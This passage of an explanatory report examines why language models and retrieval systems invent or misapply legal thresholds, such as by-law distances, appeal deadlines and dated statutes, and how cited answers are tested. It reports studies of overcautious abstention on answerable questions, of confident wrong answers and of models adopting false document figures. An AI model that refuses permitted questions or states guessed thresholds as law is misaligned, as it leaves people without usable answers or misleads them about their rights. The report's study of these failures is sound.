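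In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether a model's confidence reveals a false premise in a question. Wagner gave five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which had false premises, and scored how well various signals distinguished the two halves, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Result across the five models |
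|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| A classifier that reads the model's internal states | 0.69–0.73 |

The models were about as confident answering questions with false premises as answering sound ones. In a separate test, one model hesitated over questions about made-up countries, where confidence scored 0.90. An out-of-place name therefore seems easier to detect than a missing rule, as the drug-label and lease tests also suggested.

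Telling a model to answer only above a certain confidence works if its wrong answers come with low confidence. But when a question has a false premise, the model can be quite confident in a wrong answer, such as "3 metres" when the by-law sets no distance. Wagner therefore proposes separate cut-offs for whether the question has an answer and whether the model's answer is likely to be right. With limits on both kinds of error, this policy kept 75% of one model's correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence cut-off. That result comes from an easier set of questions, in which the wording alone often revealed which ones were unanswerable.

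Telling a model to check the premise is not enough. When Wagner did so, the model challenged sound premises as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Such a model might tell a resident that a by-law sets no distance when it requires 3 metres. Giving the same instruction only when the classifier detected a likely false premise tripled the share of challenges that were justified.

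## Why does weak retrieval make invention more likely?

If a search finds the rule, the model can copy the number instead of guessing it. *Weak retrieval* returns nothing, the wrong passage, or a related passage that does not answer the question. The related passage is probably the most troublesome, because it makes the question look answerable.

### Where the number gets lost

Suppose section 4 of the beehive by-law refers to Schedule 2 for the distance, Schedule 2 gives 3 metres, and section 9 exempts hives beside vacant land. A RAG system needs all three to tell a resident how far from the fence a hive must be. If the collection contains the by-law without its schedules, no later step can recover the figure.

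Next, software cuts each document into short passages, or *chunks*. A badly placed cut can separate the table from its heading, leaving a chunk that contains "3 m" but not the word "hive". Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. Their system could not explain why the Philippines is prone to typhoons, because the chunk with the reason referred only to "the country" and the search gave it a low score.

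The search component scores every chunk by its similarity to the question and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Section 4 should score well, since it mentions hives and boundaries. Section 9 may not, if it contains only "Section 4 does not apply beside vacant land". If section 9 is not retrieved, the model will overgeneralise the rule even if it copies section 4 and the schedule perfectly.

Many systems then use a second model to reorder the chunks, a step called *reranking*, and pass on only the top few. A beekeeping guide that recommends 10 metres could push Schedule 2 off the list. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the question was which of two defendants had the longer prison sentence. The search found one defendant's eight-year sentence, but the reranker placed it too low to pass on. The answering model received only the other defendant's four-year sentence and named it as the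 longer one.

Leung and colleagues ran a system with these steps on questions about finance, law and medicine. They examined 377 wrong answers by hand and assigned each to the earliest step that went wrong.

| Step | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting documents into chunks | 77 | 20% |
| Searching | 161 | 43% |
| Reranking | 46 | 12% |
| Writing the answer | 93 | 25% |

Three quarters of the errors therefore began before the model wrote anything. Attributing each error to its earliest fault raises the count for the early steps, since a model that received poor passages may also have misread them. But Leung and colleagues excluded faults in the collection, so counting missing schedules would increase the total.

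Some of the wrong answers show how a model fills in missing information. When asked which stock exchange listed a certain company, the model answered New York, apparently because some irrelevant chunks mentioned New York. In another case, the chunks covered a company's activities in 2018 but not its fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised no money that December. In the by-law example, the same mistake would be to tell the resident that the town sets no distance when the search had only missed Schedule 2.

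### What models do when the passages are not enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates errors caused by missing information from errors a model makes when it has the information. It defines retrieved passages as *sufficient* if someone could construct a plausible, definite answer from them. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

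The sufficiency label shows only whether the passages contain an answer. That answer may no longer be good law, because a sufficient passage may be out of date.

Joren and colleagues began with 115 questions and passages that people had labelled as sufficient or insufficient for answering the question. Many of the insufficient passages were closely related to the question and often named the same person or thing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, matched 93% of the human labels, so Joren and colleagues used it to label larger sets of questions. Checking whether the passages contained the known correct answer matched only 81% of them.

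The next table covers the hand-labelled questions. The first figure in each cell is for the 63 questions with sufficient passages, and the second is for the 52 without.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% → 10% | 14% → 40% | 2% → 50% |
| GPT-4o | 83% → 23% | 13% → 15% | 5% → 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 10% | 3% → 37% | 11% → 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% → 8% | 17% → 19% | 5% → 73% |
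| Gemma 2 27B | 71% → 10% | 25% → 35% | 3% → 56% |

All five models answered wrongly more often when the passages were insufficient, but the size of the increase varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2 wrong answers in 63 to 19 in 52, while GPT-4o gave 8 wrong answers in each group. The groups are small, so a figure like 40% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

Every model also abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient passages. This seems to conflict with the paper's main claim that models tend to hallucinate rather than abstain on such questions. That claim is based on the larger sets, which Gemini labelled and which include many multi-step questions.

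Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often when given passages. Abstentions fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the percentages include questions that the passages answered, on which a model should abstain less.

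In the larger sets, the strongest models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Some questions had only two possible answers, and sometimes the model supplied the missing fact from memory. Lucky or remembered answers make weak retrieval hard to notice. A system that answers "30 days" whenever the passages don't include the deadline will sometimes be right, and its operator may conclude that the search is working.

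Training a model on questions whose retrieved passages lack the answer can make it guess more often. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 questions with their correct answers, whether or not the passages contained those answers. On one set of test questions, its abstentions fell from 12% to zero and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 69%. They then changed a fifth of the training answers to "I don't know", all for questions with insufficient passages. The retrained model abstained on 2% of the test questions, still below the original 12%.

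### Newer models

*DeclineCraft* looks separately at questions that the collection cannot answer, and finds that retrieval made models abstain more often on them. Gemini 3 Flash correctly abstained on 4% of these questions without a search and on 71% after one search. GPT-5 mini rose from 43% to 70%. These models seem to treat a search that finds no answer as a reason to decline.

Letting the models search repeatedly undid part of the gain. Correct abstention fell to 67% for Gemini 3 Flash and 53% for GPT-5 mini, while the share of answerable questions that GPT-5 mini attempted rose only from 98% to 99%. Abstention may have fallen because each further search brings in more text that looks relevant, but the figures don't establish the cause.

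Models also fail differently depending on what is wrong with the evidence. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that when the evidence was insufficient, many models gave plausible but unsupported answers, and when sources contradicted each other, many relied on one without checking it against the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every contradiction and abstained, but it also abstained on 26% of the questions it could have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. A resident whose search returns both a draft by-law and the adopted one would want a model that abstains when sources conflict but still answers the questions it can.

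The evidence is less direct for the newest models. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each abstained about 11 percentage points more often when the correct option was missing, the largest increases among eight models. But Astra abstained on 63% of the questions even when the correct option was there. A multiple-choice test also shows little about how these models would handle a by-law that is only partly relevant.

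### Can one correct fact make things worse?

A search may also find only part of what the model needs. Suppose the required distance for a hive depends on the zoning district, and the resident gives only the name of their street. The model has to find the district, then the schedule for that district, then the distance in the schedule. If the search finds only the district, the model has that fact right but still has to fill in the schedule and the distance.

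Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that this can be worse than having no confirmed fact. Lathkar gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 retrieved passages for 160 three-step general-knowledge questions, then supplied the correct answers to zero, one, two or all three steps.

To measure confident error, Lathkar first used a program to score how confident each answer sounded, based on its hedging phrases and how many specific names it contained. Lathkar then separated the 99 questions for which a more elaborate search method that links facts in a graph led to a better answer from the 61 for which it did not. In the first group, the original answer was presumably poor. The measure, PHC, is the probability that a randomly chosen question from the first group received a more confident answer than one from the second. A PHC of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative, and a higher value means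 that the model tends to sound more confident where its answer is worse.

| Correct facts added | PHC with retrieved passages | PHC without passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| One | 0.656 | 0.534 |
| Two | 0.595 | 0.522 |
| Three | 0.536 | 0.541 |

One correct fact raised PHC when the model had passages and lowered it when the model had none. Lathkar's explanation is that the confirmed fact commits the model to a line of reasoning, and the passages then supply names and details that seem to fit the remaining steps. The model fills in those steps from memory and writes the result fluently. Without passages, it has less material to make those steps look supported.

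The explanation is plausible, but the rise is only 0.043. With groups of 99 and 61 questions, the usual formula gives each PHC value a 95% margin of error of about ±0.08. The margin for the change could be smaller, since the questions are the same each time, but Lathkar does not report it. The published significance tests compare each value with 0.5, so they don't show that the rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is more than chance.

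The rise also disappears in several other versions of the experiment. With a second way of scoring confidence, Sonnet's PHC fell from 0.616 to 0.589 after one fact. It also fell slightly on two-step and four-step questions, although Lathkar's proposed law predicts a small rise for four steps. Llama 3.1 8B showed no rise after one fact. Claude Haiku 4.5's PHC peaked at two facts with the first scoring method and at one with the second.

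PHC only compares how confident two groups of answers sound, so it could rise while the number of wrong answers falls. A rise in PHC therefore doesn't establish the increase in confident wrong answers that the paper's abstract describes. A better-supported finding is that three correct facts brought PHC close to 0.5 for both Claude models under both confidence scores. This suggests that the models sounded sure of themselves because facts were missing, and that retrieving all the facts removes the problem. It is still a hypothesis that retrieving exactly one fact does extra harm.

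### When memory and the passage disagree

Sometimes the search finds a passage with the right number, but the model learned a different one in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested six models of the time on 1,294 questions, each with a document containing the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by various amounts and asked again.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation in adults, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o's answer from memory was 20 mg.

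| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its wrong answer when the document gave the right maximum dose, but it also accepted a false dose of 45 mg. It rejected the other false doses and went back to its own wrong figure. A maximum dose is a threshold, so this example is close to the legal case.

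Across all the questions, models kept their own wrong answer in 4% to 7% of cases in which the document was right. But when the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 31% of the time and GPT-4o did so 61% of the time. Models followed the document less often when its value was extreme or when they had given their own answer a high probability. A neighbouring town's distance is not extreme and is hard to contradict from memory, so a model would probably adopt it.

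Drug doses were harder to copy correctly than most other facts. Given the correct document, GPT-4o answered 86% of the dose questions correctly, compared with 94% of all questions. Adding four more documents lowered its accuracy on doses to 82%, and Claude Opus's from 83% to 72%. Retrieving more passages can therefore make the model less likely to use the right one, even though the right one is more likely to be among them.

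Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models follow the passage they are given or their own memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study in which models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time with a 2024 study in which they followed the passage 96% of the time. The first study swapped a name in an existing passage, while the second used fluent text written to support the false answer. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Plausible text can still mislead newer models. In a test the paper cites, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it could answer from memory fell from 89% to 34% when it received such text contradicting the correct answer.

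Amended rules may be an exception to this deference. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages were least persuasive on facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than how well known it was. Training text may contain several versions of such a fact, and probably does for a threshold that a legislature has amended. If the finding carries over to law, a model would be least likely to accept a new figure when its memory is out of date.

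No simple mechanism inside a model decides between the passage and memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes research on attention heads that favour one or the other, and notes that the same head can change roles when the conflict between them changes slightly. *MemoReason* (2026) offers a way to test the effect of memory without examining the model's internals. It replaces familiar names, numbers and legal instruments in a document with fictitious ones and keeps the reasoning the same. If a model reads the fictitious version better than the real one, its memory of the original was interfering with its reading.

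### A speed table split across two pages

The most relevant of these experiments to invented thresholds uses UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in cars. In *Think Inside the Chunk*, Zolfaghari, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write the test scenarios the regulation calls for, including test speeds and the speed at which a car may still hit the obstacle. They compared the results with 59 scenarios they had written by hand from the regulation.

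Many of the required speeds are in one table. The table splits across two pages of the PDF after the row for 42 km/h, so the conversion software produces two tables. The paragraph that governs the test refers only to "the following table". An ordinary search can find that paragraph and still miss the table, because it shares almost no words with the question. When that happened, the models left out the speed or gave one that is not in the regulation.

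Zolfaghari and colleagues built RegulaRAG, a system that attaches tables and cross-referenced paragraphs to each chunk before searching. They compared it with several other search methods and with giving the models none of the regulation. The table shows F1 scores, which reach 100 when a model writes all the required scenarios and no wrong ones.

| Scenario and model | No regulation text | Simple search | RegulaRAG |
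|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car, GPT-4o | 22 | 8 | 77 |
| Stationary car, DeepSeek-chat | 74 | 0 | 86 |
| Stationary car, Llama 3.3 | 50 | 77 | 77 |
| Moving car, GPT-4o | 97 | 89 | 97 |
| Moving car, DeepSeek-chat | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| Moving car, Llama 3.3 | 97 | 0 | 97 |

In five of the six rows, simple search did worse than no search. For scenarios with pedestrians, all three methods scored at least 92, probably because the regulation puts those rules and their table in one self-contained section. Simple search lowered scores where the model had to combine paragraphs and tables from different places.

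Each of these scores comes from a single run. A score of 0 may reflect one mistake repeated in every scenario, since a wrong number could be enough to fail the match. The models also received a sample scenario and may have learned parts of this widely published regulation in training. Without any text, they would presumably score far lower on a small town's by-law.

Models still made errors when they had the right table. Zolfaghari and colleagues found that models often confused the loaded and unloaded conditions, which are in neighbouring columns. For example, when a car approaches a stationary one at 42 km/h, the same row gives a maximum impact speed of 10 km/h if the car is loaded and 0 if it is not. The researchers also report that models sometimes misread or ignore values in a table they have received, but they don't count how often.

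### What remains after the search improves

Leung and colleagues tried to improve their system's search by cutting documents at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths and passing more chunks to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. A program assigned each error to a step. By its count, errors before the writing step fell from 560 to 246, but errors in the writing step rose from 272 to 288, and the ones it classed as fabricated content rose from 34 to 53.

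The program agreed with human reviewers about which step caused an error only 58% of the time, so the split is approximate. Some of the added writing errors may come from questions that used to fail at an earlier step. Still, nothing suggests that better passages made the model use them more accurately. In one writing error, a user asked what sentences two defendants had received. The model gave the first defendant's sentence correctly, but for the second, who had received five years, it answered that he or she had the right to appeal within 30 days.

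Reliable answers about rules therefore require good retrieval, because a model without the governing text can only get a number right from memory or by luck. Good retrieval is not enough, though, since a model given the right page can still take its answer from the wrong line.

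## How does a real rule get applied where it does not govern?

A model can cite a real rule when it overgeneralises. In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, someone who lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure.

### Thirty days or sixty

The 30-day limit is a real rule. It appears in the Fourth Circuit's *Federal and Local Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2026), a federal appeals court's official copy, current as of 23 March 2026. Paragraph (A) gives the losing side in a civil case 30 days from the entry of the judgment to file a notice of appeal, "except as provided in" three other provisions. One of them, paragraph (B), gives 60 days if a party is the United States, a federal agency, or a federal officer or employee facing a claim over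 official duties. The department is a federal agency, so the person has 60 days.

Other facts change the deadline too. The dates below assume that the court entered its judgment on 2 March 2026.

| Facts | Last day to file | Part of Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil case against a private opponent | 1 April | (a)(1)(A): 30 days |
| Civil case against the department | 1 May | (a)(1)(B): 60 days |
| The same, but the loser asked for a new trial in time and the court refused on 15 May | 14 July | (a)(4): the 60 days run from the refusal |
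| Criminal case, appeal by the defendant | 16 March | (b)(1): 14 days |

Even the 60-day deadline can be applied too broadly. Rule 4 covers federal district court judgments, so it doesn't set the deadline for challenging a decision the department made internally.

A person who wrongly believes they have 30 days to appeal loses little if they file early, but someone who asks on day 40 may give up an appeal they still have 20 days to file. It is worse to believe the limit is 60 days when the opponent is a private party and the limit is 30. The Appellate Rules Advisory Committee's *Report to Standing Committee* describes these periods as jurisdictional, which means that a court has no power to hear a late appeal. The district court can extend the time for good cause or excusable neglect, but only if the person asks within 30 days after the deadline, so someone who waits until day 60 has reached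 the last day to ask.

The exception clause is in the same sentence as the 30 days, where anyone who reads the whole sentence will see it, but a citation that quotes only the words about 30 days omits it.

### Dropped exceptions

Some of the clearest figures on how often models drop qualifications come from science rather than law. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as broader than its source if it dropped a quantity or a restriction to particular people, restated a past-tense result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

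In one example, the abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while Claude models did so in at most 20%. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet overgeneralised less. These rates include changes that many readers would find harmless, such as "was associated" becoming "is associated". The models date from early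 2025 or before.

A lost condition matters when someone summarises a by-law, though tense rarely does. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, call the legal version *silent scope omission*, in which a model applies a general rule but drops an exception, or an exception to the exception. They collected 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, US tax law, the GDPR and company policies. The models had to map which clauses override which in each provision, and match a map that legally trained annotators had checked.

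Three leading models scored between 0.55 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect, at picking out exceptions in passages that had them. Attaching clauses to the right rule was much harder. GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on passages without an exception, 0.18 with one, and 0.07 when the exception had its own exception. A model can therefore quote the right exception and still apply it to the wrong rule. The scoring is demanding, though, since at first the annotators' own maps of the attachments matched exactly only 66% of the time. Drawing a map is also harder than answering a question.

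Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B" and asked whether particular applicants qualified. On a fictional law about certifying spacecraft, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 61 of 68 scenarios. They ran each of the other seven scenarios ten times, and it was wrong all 70 times. Repeating a question can expose a guessed number, but it would not have exposed these errors.

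In all seven cases, the model rejected an eligible applicant. A prompt telling it to check each exemption separately cut the wrong rejections to four but produced 20 wrong acceptances. By April 2026, a month later, most of the original errors had disappeared under the same model name. Simpson and colleagues have an interest in the comparison because their company makes a rule engine that competes with the models, but they reported the improvement themselves.

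*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test on Korean court work, describes answers that reach the correct conclusion but leave out legally essential material. A reader without the original judgment is unlikely to notice the omission.

### The rule of another place

A user may ask a question without saying which country it concerns. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They ran each prompt in English and Chinese under three system prompts (standing instructions from whoever runs the model), then labelled by hand the country assumed in each of the 2,520 replies.

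When instructed to give a single answer, the models assumed US rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed the same tendency. Without that instruction, replies in English often compared several countries or stayed general. A company that tells its chatbot to give one direct answer may therefore make this error more likely.

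The language of a question doesn't reliably show which law applies. A student from Shanghai who rents a flat in Berlin may ask about the deposit in Chinese, but needs an answer based on German tenancy law, not Chinese or American law. The prompts gave only a topic, however, and real questions usually contain more clues, such as a currency or the name of an agency. Naming the place doesn't fully solve the problem, since Curran and colleagues named the city each time and still found more errors for Sydney than for Los Angeles.

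### The rule of another year

A model may apply a rule that a legislature has since changed, or apply today's rule to events that an older rule governs. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested for both errors in *Asking For An Old Friend*, using 312 questions on German statutes. Gemini 3 Pro drafted 697 questions with answers, and legal experts kept the 312 that were sound.

One question concerns an auditor whose careless work in March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, and the cap is now €1.5 million. A model that applies the current cap wrongly tells the company that it can recover the full loss. The €1.5 million cap is real and comes from the right section of the law, but it took effect too late to apply to this case.

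Prior and colleagues compared models working from memory, models with web search, and models whose software read the date in the question and supplied only the law in force on that date. The table gives the share of answers with a fully correct outcome, excluding the 84 questions that combine several provisions. Ranges show the results from two ways of searching the dated law.

| Questions and model | Memory only | Web search | Law in force on the date |
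|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after training, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Law changed after training, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| Older law governs, ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Older law governs, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| Older law governs, DeepSeek v3.2 | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a score of 40% or 50% may be largely due to luck. On questions about changes made after its training, ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right from memory but never gave fully correct reasoning. The prompt gave the models a sentence to use if they didn't have enough information to answer. ChatGPT-5.1 never used it on these 115 questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it 22 times.

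Prior and colleagues call their evidence of a bias towards newer law mixed, because only the models with web search did clearly worse on older events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, found a much stronger bias in Chinese civil law. China's Civil Code replaced several statutes in 2021, but courts still apply the old ones to many earlier events. From 51,956 judgments issued between 2022 and 2024, half of them under the old statutes, they drew samples and gave nine models the facts and the claims. The models had to name the provisions that applied, and the score for each case was

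score = provisions cited in the right version / provisions cited by the court, the model or both

If the court applied two articles of the old Contract Law, a model that cites one of them and the Civil Code's version of the other scores 1/2.

At their strongest reasoning settings, all nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Ignorance doesn't explain the gap, because in a separate quiz the models matched 88% to 100% of provisions to the right statute and correctly answered more than 80% of questions about which version applies when. A hint to consider when the events took place, with no rule for choosing a version, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 0.13 to 0.50 at its medium setting. The same hint raised Claude Opus 4.6's score only from 0.01 to 0.11 at its maximum setting.

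A difference between the two tasks may explain the disagreement. Each German question contains a date chosen to point to one version. A Chinese case decided in 2023 may depend on a guarantee from 2016 and several later events, and the model has to work out which of them counts.

Applying the rule in force on the right date may still give the wrong answer, because lawmakers often write special rules for the changeover. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) turned Korea's definition of a small or medium-sized company into a program and compared its results with 10,901 statements by listed companies about their own status. Korea introduced new size limits in 2015, but a transitional provision outside the main text of the statute let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A company over the new limit in 2017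 could therefore still count as small or medium-sized.

Adding the transitional provision and a related restriction raised the program's agreement with the companies from 83–86% to 89–90% for the 2015 to 2017 financial years. In this case, using the wrong revenue limits had less effect than leaving out the transitional provision. Applying the 2025 limits to every year from 2015 to 2023 changed only 3.5% of the decisions on size.

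Bae also reports a case in which a model did not need the legal text to get dated thresholds right. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations to keep the right to offer them. For complex pancreatic surgery, the minimum was 10 in 2022 and 2023 and 15 in 2024. Bae had models write programs that decide which hospitals qualify, and scored them so that always giving the same verdict would earn 0.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash's programs scored 0.848 when it wrote them without legal text, 0.811 with the current rules and 0.796 with the rules in force at the time. Bae concludes that the model appears to know the published thresholds.

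That ranking is fragile because the last figure would rise to 0.863 without one program that mostly returned no verdict. The current German rules also still list the minimums for earlier years, so a model that reads only the newest version can find the old number. The result doesn't hold for every model. GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.855 with the rules in force at the time and 0.708 with the current ones. Some models evidently remember national thresholds that appear in many places.

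### Advice presented as law

A number can come from the right jurisdiction and year without being legally binding, like the 16°C that a British code of practice suggests for workplaces. Lawyers distinguish binding authority, which a court must follow, from persuasive authority, which it may follow if it finds the reasoning convincing. Taranukhin and Shwartz give dissenting opinions and trial court rulings as examples of sources that an answer may wrongly present as binding.

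Guidance can matter a great deal in practice. Korea's Ministry of Government Legislation publishes interpretations that officials generally follow, although, as Bae notes, they do not bind the courts. A company applying for a subsidy would want to know how the ministry reads the rule. An answer should attribute that reading to the ministry, so that the company knows it could still argue for a different one in court.

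Sometimes a rule has no official reading. Bae found no court decision or ministry interpretation on whether companies covered by the Korean transitional provision could have a further three-year grace period after March 2018. The companies' own statements fit the stricter reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the choice of reading matters, and the more generous one in 59. If a model's answer presents either reading as the rule, readers can't tell that the question is open.

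None of these studies measures how often models present guidance as law. Taranukhin and Shwartz predict that existing tests miss many such errors, but have not yet checked this on answers from real systems.

### Is the default rule good enough?

The answer "you have 30 days" is true for most people, but not everyone. A finding in Congress' *Appeal Time Clarification Act of 2011* (2011) gives 30 days as the time to appeal "for most civil actions", but 60 days for all parties when the United States, or one of its officers or agencies, is a party.

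The default is fine for someone whose facts fit it, and Taranukhin and Shwartz accept it when the opponent is private. It is wrong for the person who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs. They named their opponent in the question, so the model had no reason to rely on what is true of most litigants.

Often the user doesn't say who the opponent was. Suppose 100 people ask how long they have to appeal a federal civil judgment, and 85 faced private opponents while 15 faced a federal agency (an invented split). "30 days" is right for 85 of them. "30 days, or 60 if the federal government is a party" is right for all 100 and is only a few words longer. A refusal misleads nobody, but it leaves all 100 without a deadline while their time to appeal runs out.

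When a rule has a textual basis and readers can tell whether its condition applies to them, stating the default with its condition is therefore better than refusing to answer. Most people know whether they sued a federal agency. The condition is harder to judge when a federal employee is sued personally, because the longer period depends on whether the conduct was connected with official duties. The Appellate Rules Advisory Committee heard concerns that people would rely on the 60-day period and then learn from a court that it did not apply, and added wording to protect some of them. In a doubtful case, the answer should give both periods and recommend filing within the shorter one. Choosing the stricter figure works for filing deadlines but isn't always safe elsewhere. A resident who follows an unnecessarily large hive distance may find that a small garden has no room for a hive.

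Some questions have no sensible default answer. Hive distances vary from town to town, so a model that doesn't know the town should ask. Wang and Suresh recommend either asking for the location or stating which place the answer covers. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of answers to information-seeking questions, penalises US-specific answers when nothing in the question points to the United States, unless they are prominently labelled as US-specific or tell the user to check local rules. Labelling the answer is honest, but a tenant in Leeds still can't use an American notice period.

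## How is an answer with citations tested against its sources?

A tester splits the answer into claims, finds the passage cited for each one, and decides whether the passage supports the claim. People can do this reliably but slowly. Models are faster, but they often mark a claim as supported just because its source is real and on the right topic.

### From an answer to a list of claims

The invented answer about beehives was that section 4 of the by-law requires hives to be 3 metres from a boundary and gives owners 14 days to move one. That sentence has one citation but at least three claims: section 4 governs the distance, the distance is 3 metres, and owners have 14 days. The section requires only "a reasonable distance", so it supports just the first claim.

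The score depends on how finely the tester splits the answer. The sentence gets 0 out of 1 when scored as a whole and 1 out of 3 when split into three claims. Adding a few safe remarks about the by-law would raise the score further. Taranukhin and Shwartz would count only *consequential claims*, statements that would plausibly change what the user does if they were false. "Owners have 14 days" is consequential, but "deadlines vary, so check local rules" usually isn't.

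Some claims need rewriting before they can be checked, because a sentence such as "It must be 3 metres" is unclear without its context. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a system that checks citations in research papers. The system restates each claim, has a model look for evidence in the cited work, and then classifies the citation.

The tester also needs rules for what counts as support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of medical answers that quote clinical guidelines, instructs its model judge to treat the quotation as the only evidence. If the quotation contradicts even one point of the claim, the verdict is "contradicted". If two verdicts seem equally justified, the claim gets the lower one. A judge following these rules could not accept 3 metres just because many by-laws require it.

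Even careful writing can fail when its claims are checked against their sources. During the preparation of *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), every quantitative claim from outside sources was checked against an exact quotation. Five of the fifteen claims in the first draft failed. A source contradicted one, and the other four, like overgeneralised rules, were broader than the evidence.

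### Citation recall and precision

ALCE, a benchmark that Gao, Yen and colleagues published in 2023, defines two scores for this procedure. It treats each sentence as a claim and uses a model to judge whether the cited passages imply it.

citation recall = sentences that their citations, taken together, support / all sentences

citation precision = citations that contribute to supporting their sentence / all citations

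A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. A citation contributes if its sentence is supported and the citation either supports that sentence by itself or is needed alongside the sentence's other citations.

Suppose section 4 referred to Schedule 2 for the distance and Schedule 2 gave 3 metres. An answer says that hives must stand 3 metres from a boundary, and cites section 4, Schedule 2 and section 7, which is about registering hives. The citations together support the sentence, so recall is 1. Section 4 and Schedule 2 are both needed, but section 7 adds nothing, so precision is 2/3. The invented answer, split into three claims that each cite section 4, scores 1/3 on both measures.

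Both measures compare an answer with the passages it cites. They don't test whether those passages apply to the case, so an answer that accurately repeats a by-law from the wrong town would score 1 on both.

### Which checks catch the invented 3 metres?

The table shows four checks on the claim "section 4 requires 3 metres from a boundary". In every column, the tester reads only the copy of section 4 that the answer cites.

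| Check | Section 4 gives no figure | It gives 3 metres for footpaths only | It gave 3 metres, but this copy is out of date | It refers to Schedule 2, which gives 3 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Is it on the topic? | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Does it contain the number? | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Does it support the claim? | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
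| Is the claim true? | No | No | No | Yes |

Checking that the source exists and is on topic misses the false claim every time. Searching the source for the number catches the invention in the first column, and a simple program can do it, but this check accepts the footpath distance. Checking whether the source supports the claim catches both. In the last two columns, even a careful reader gets the wrong result when using an old copy or a section without its schedule.

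The number check also needs to recognise that "3 m" and "three metres" are the same distance.

### Tests of commercial legal research tools

In 2024 Magesh and colleagues tested products that search legal databases before answering. A Thomson Reuters executive had said in an interview that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and preregistered them, recording the plan before the test so that they could not quietly drop questions afterwards. They asked three products and GPT-4 the questions, then reviewed the answers by hand.

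They judged separately whether an answer's statements about the law were true (correctness) and whether its sources supported them (groundedness).

| | Cited source supports it | Cited source does not support it | No source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate | Hallucination | Incomplete |
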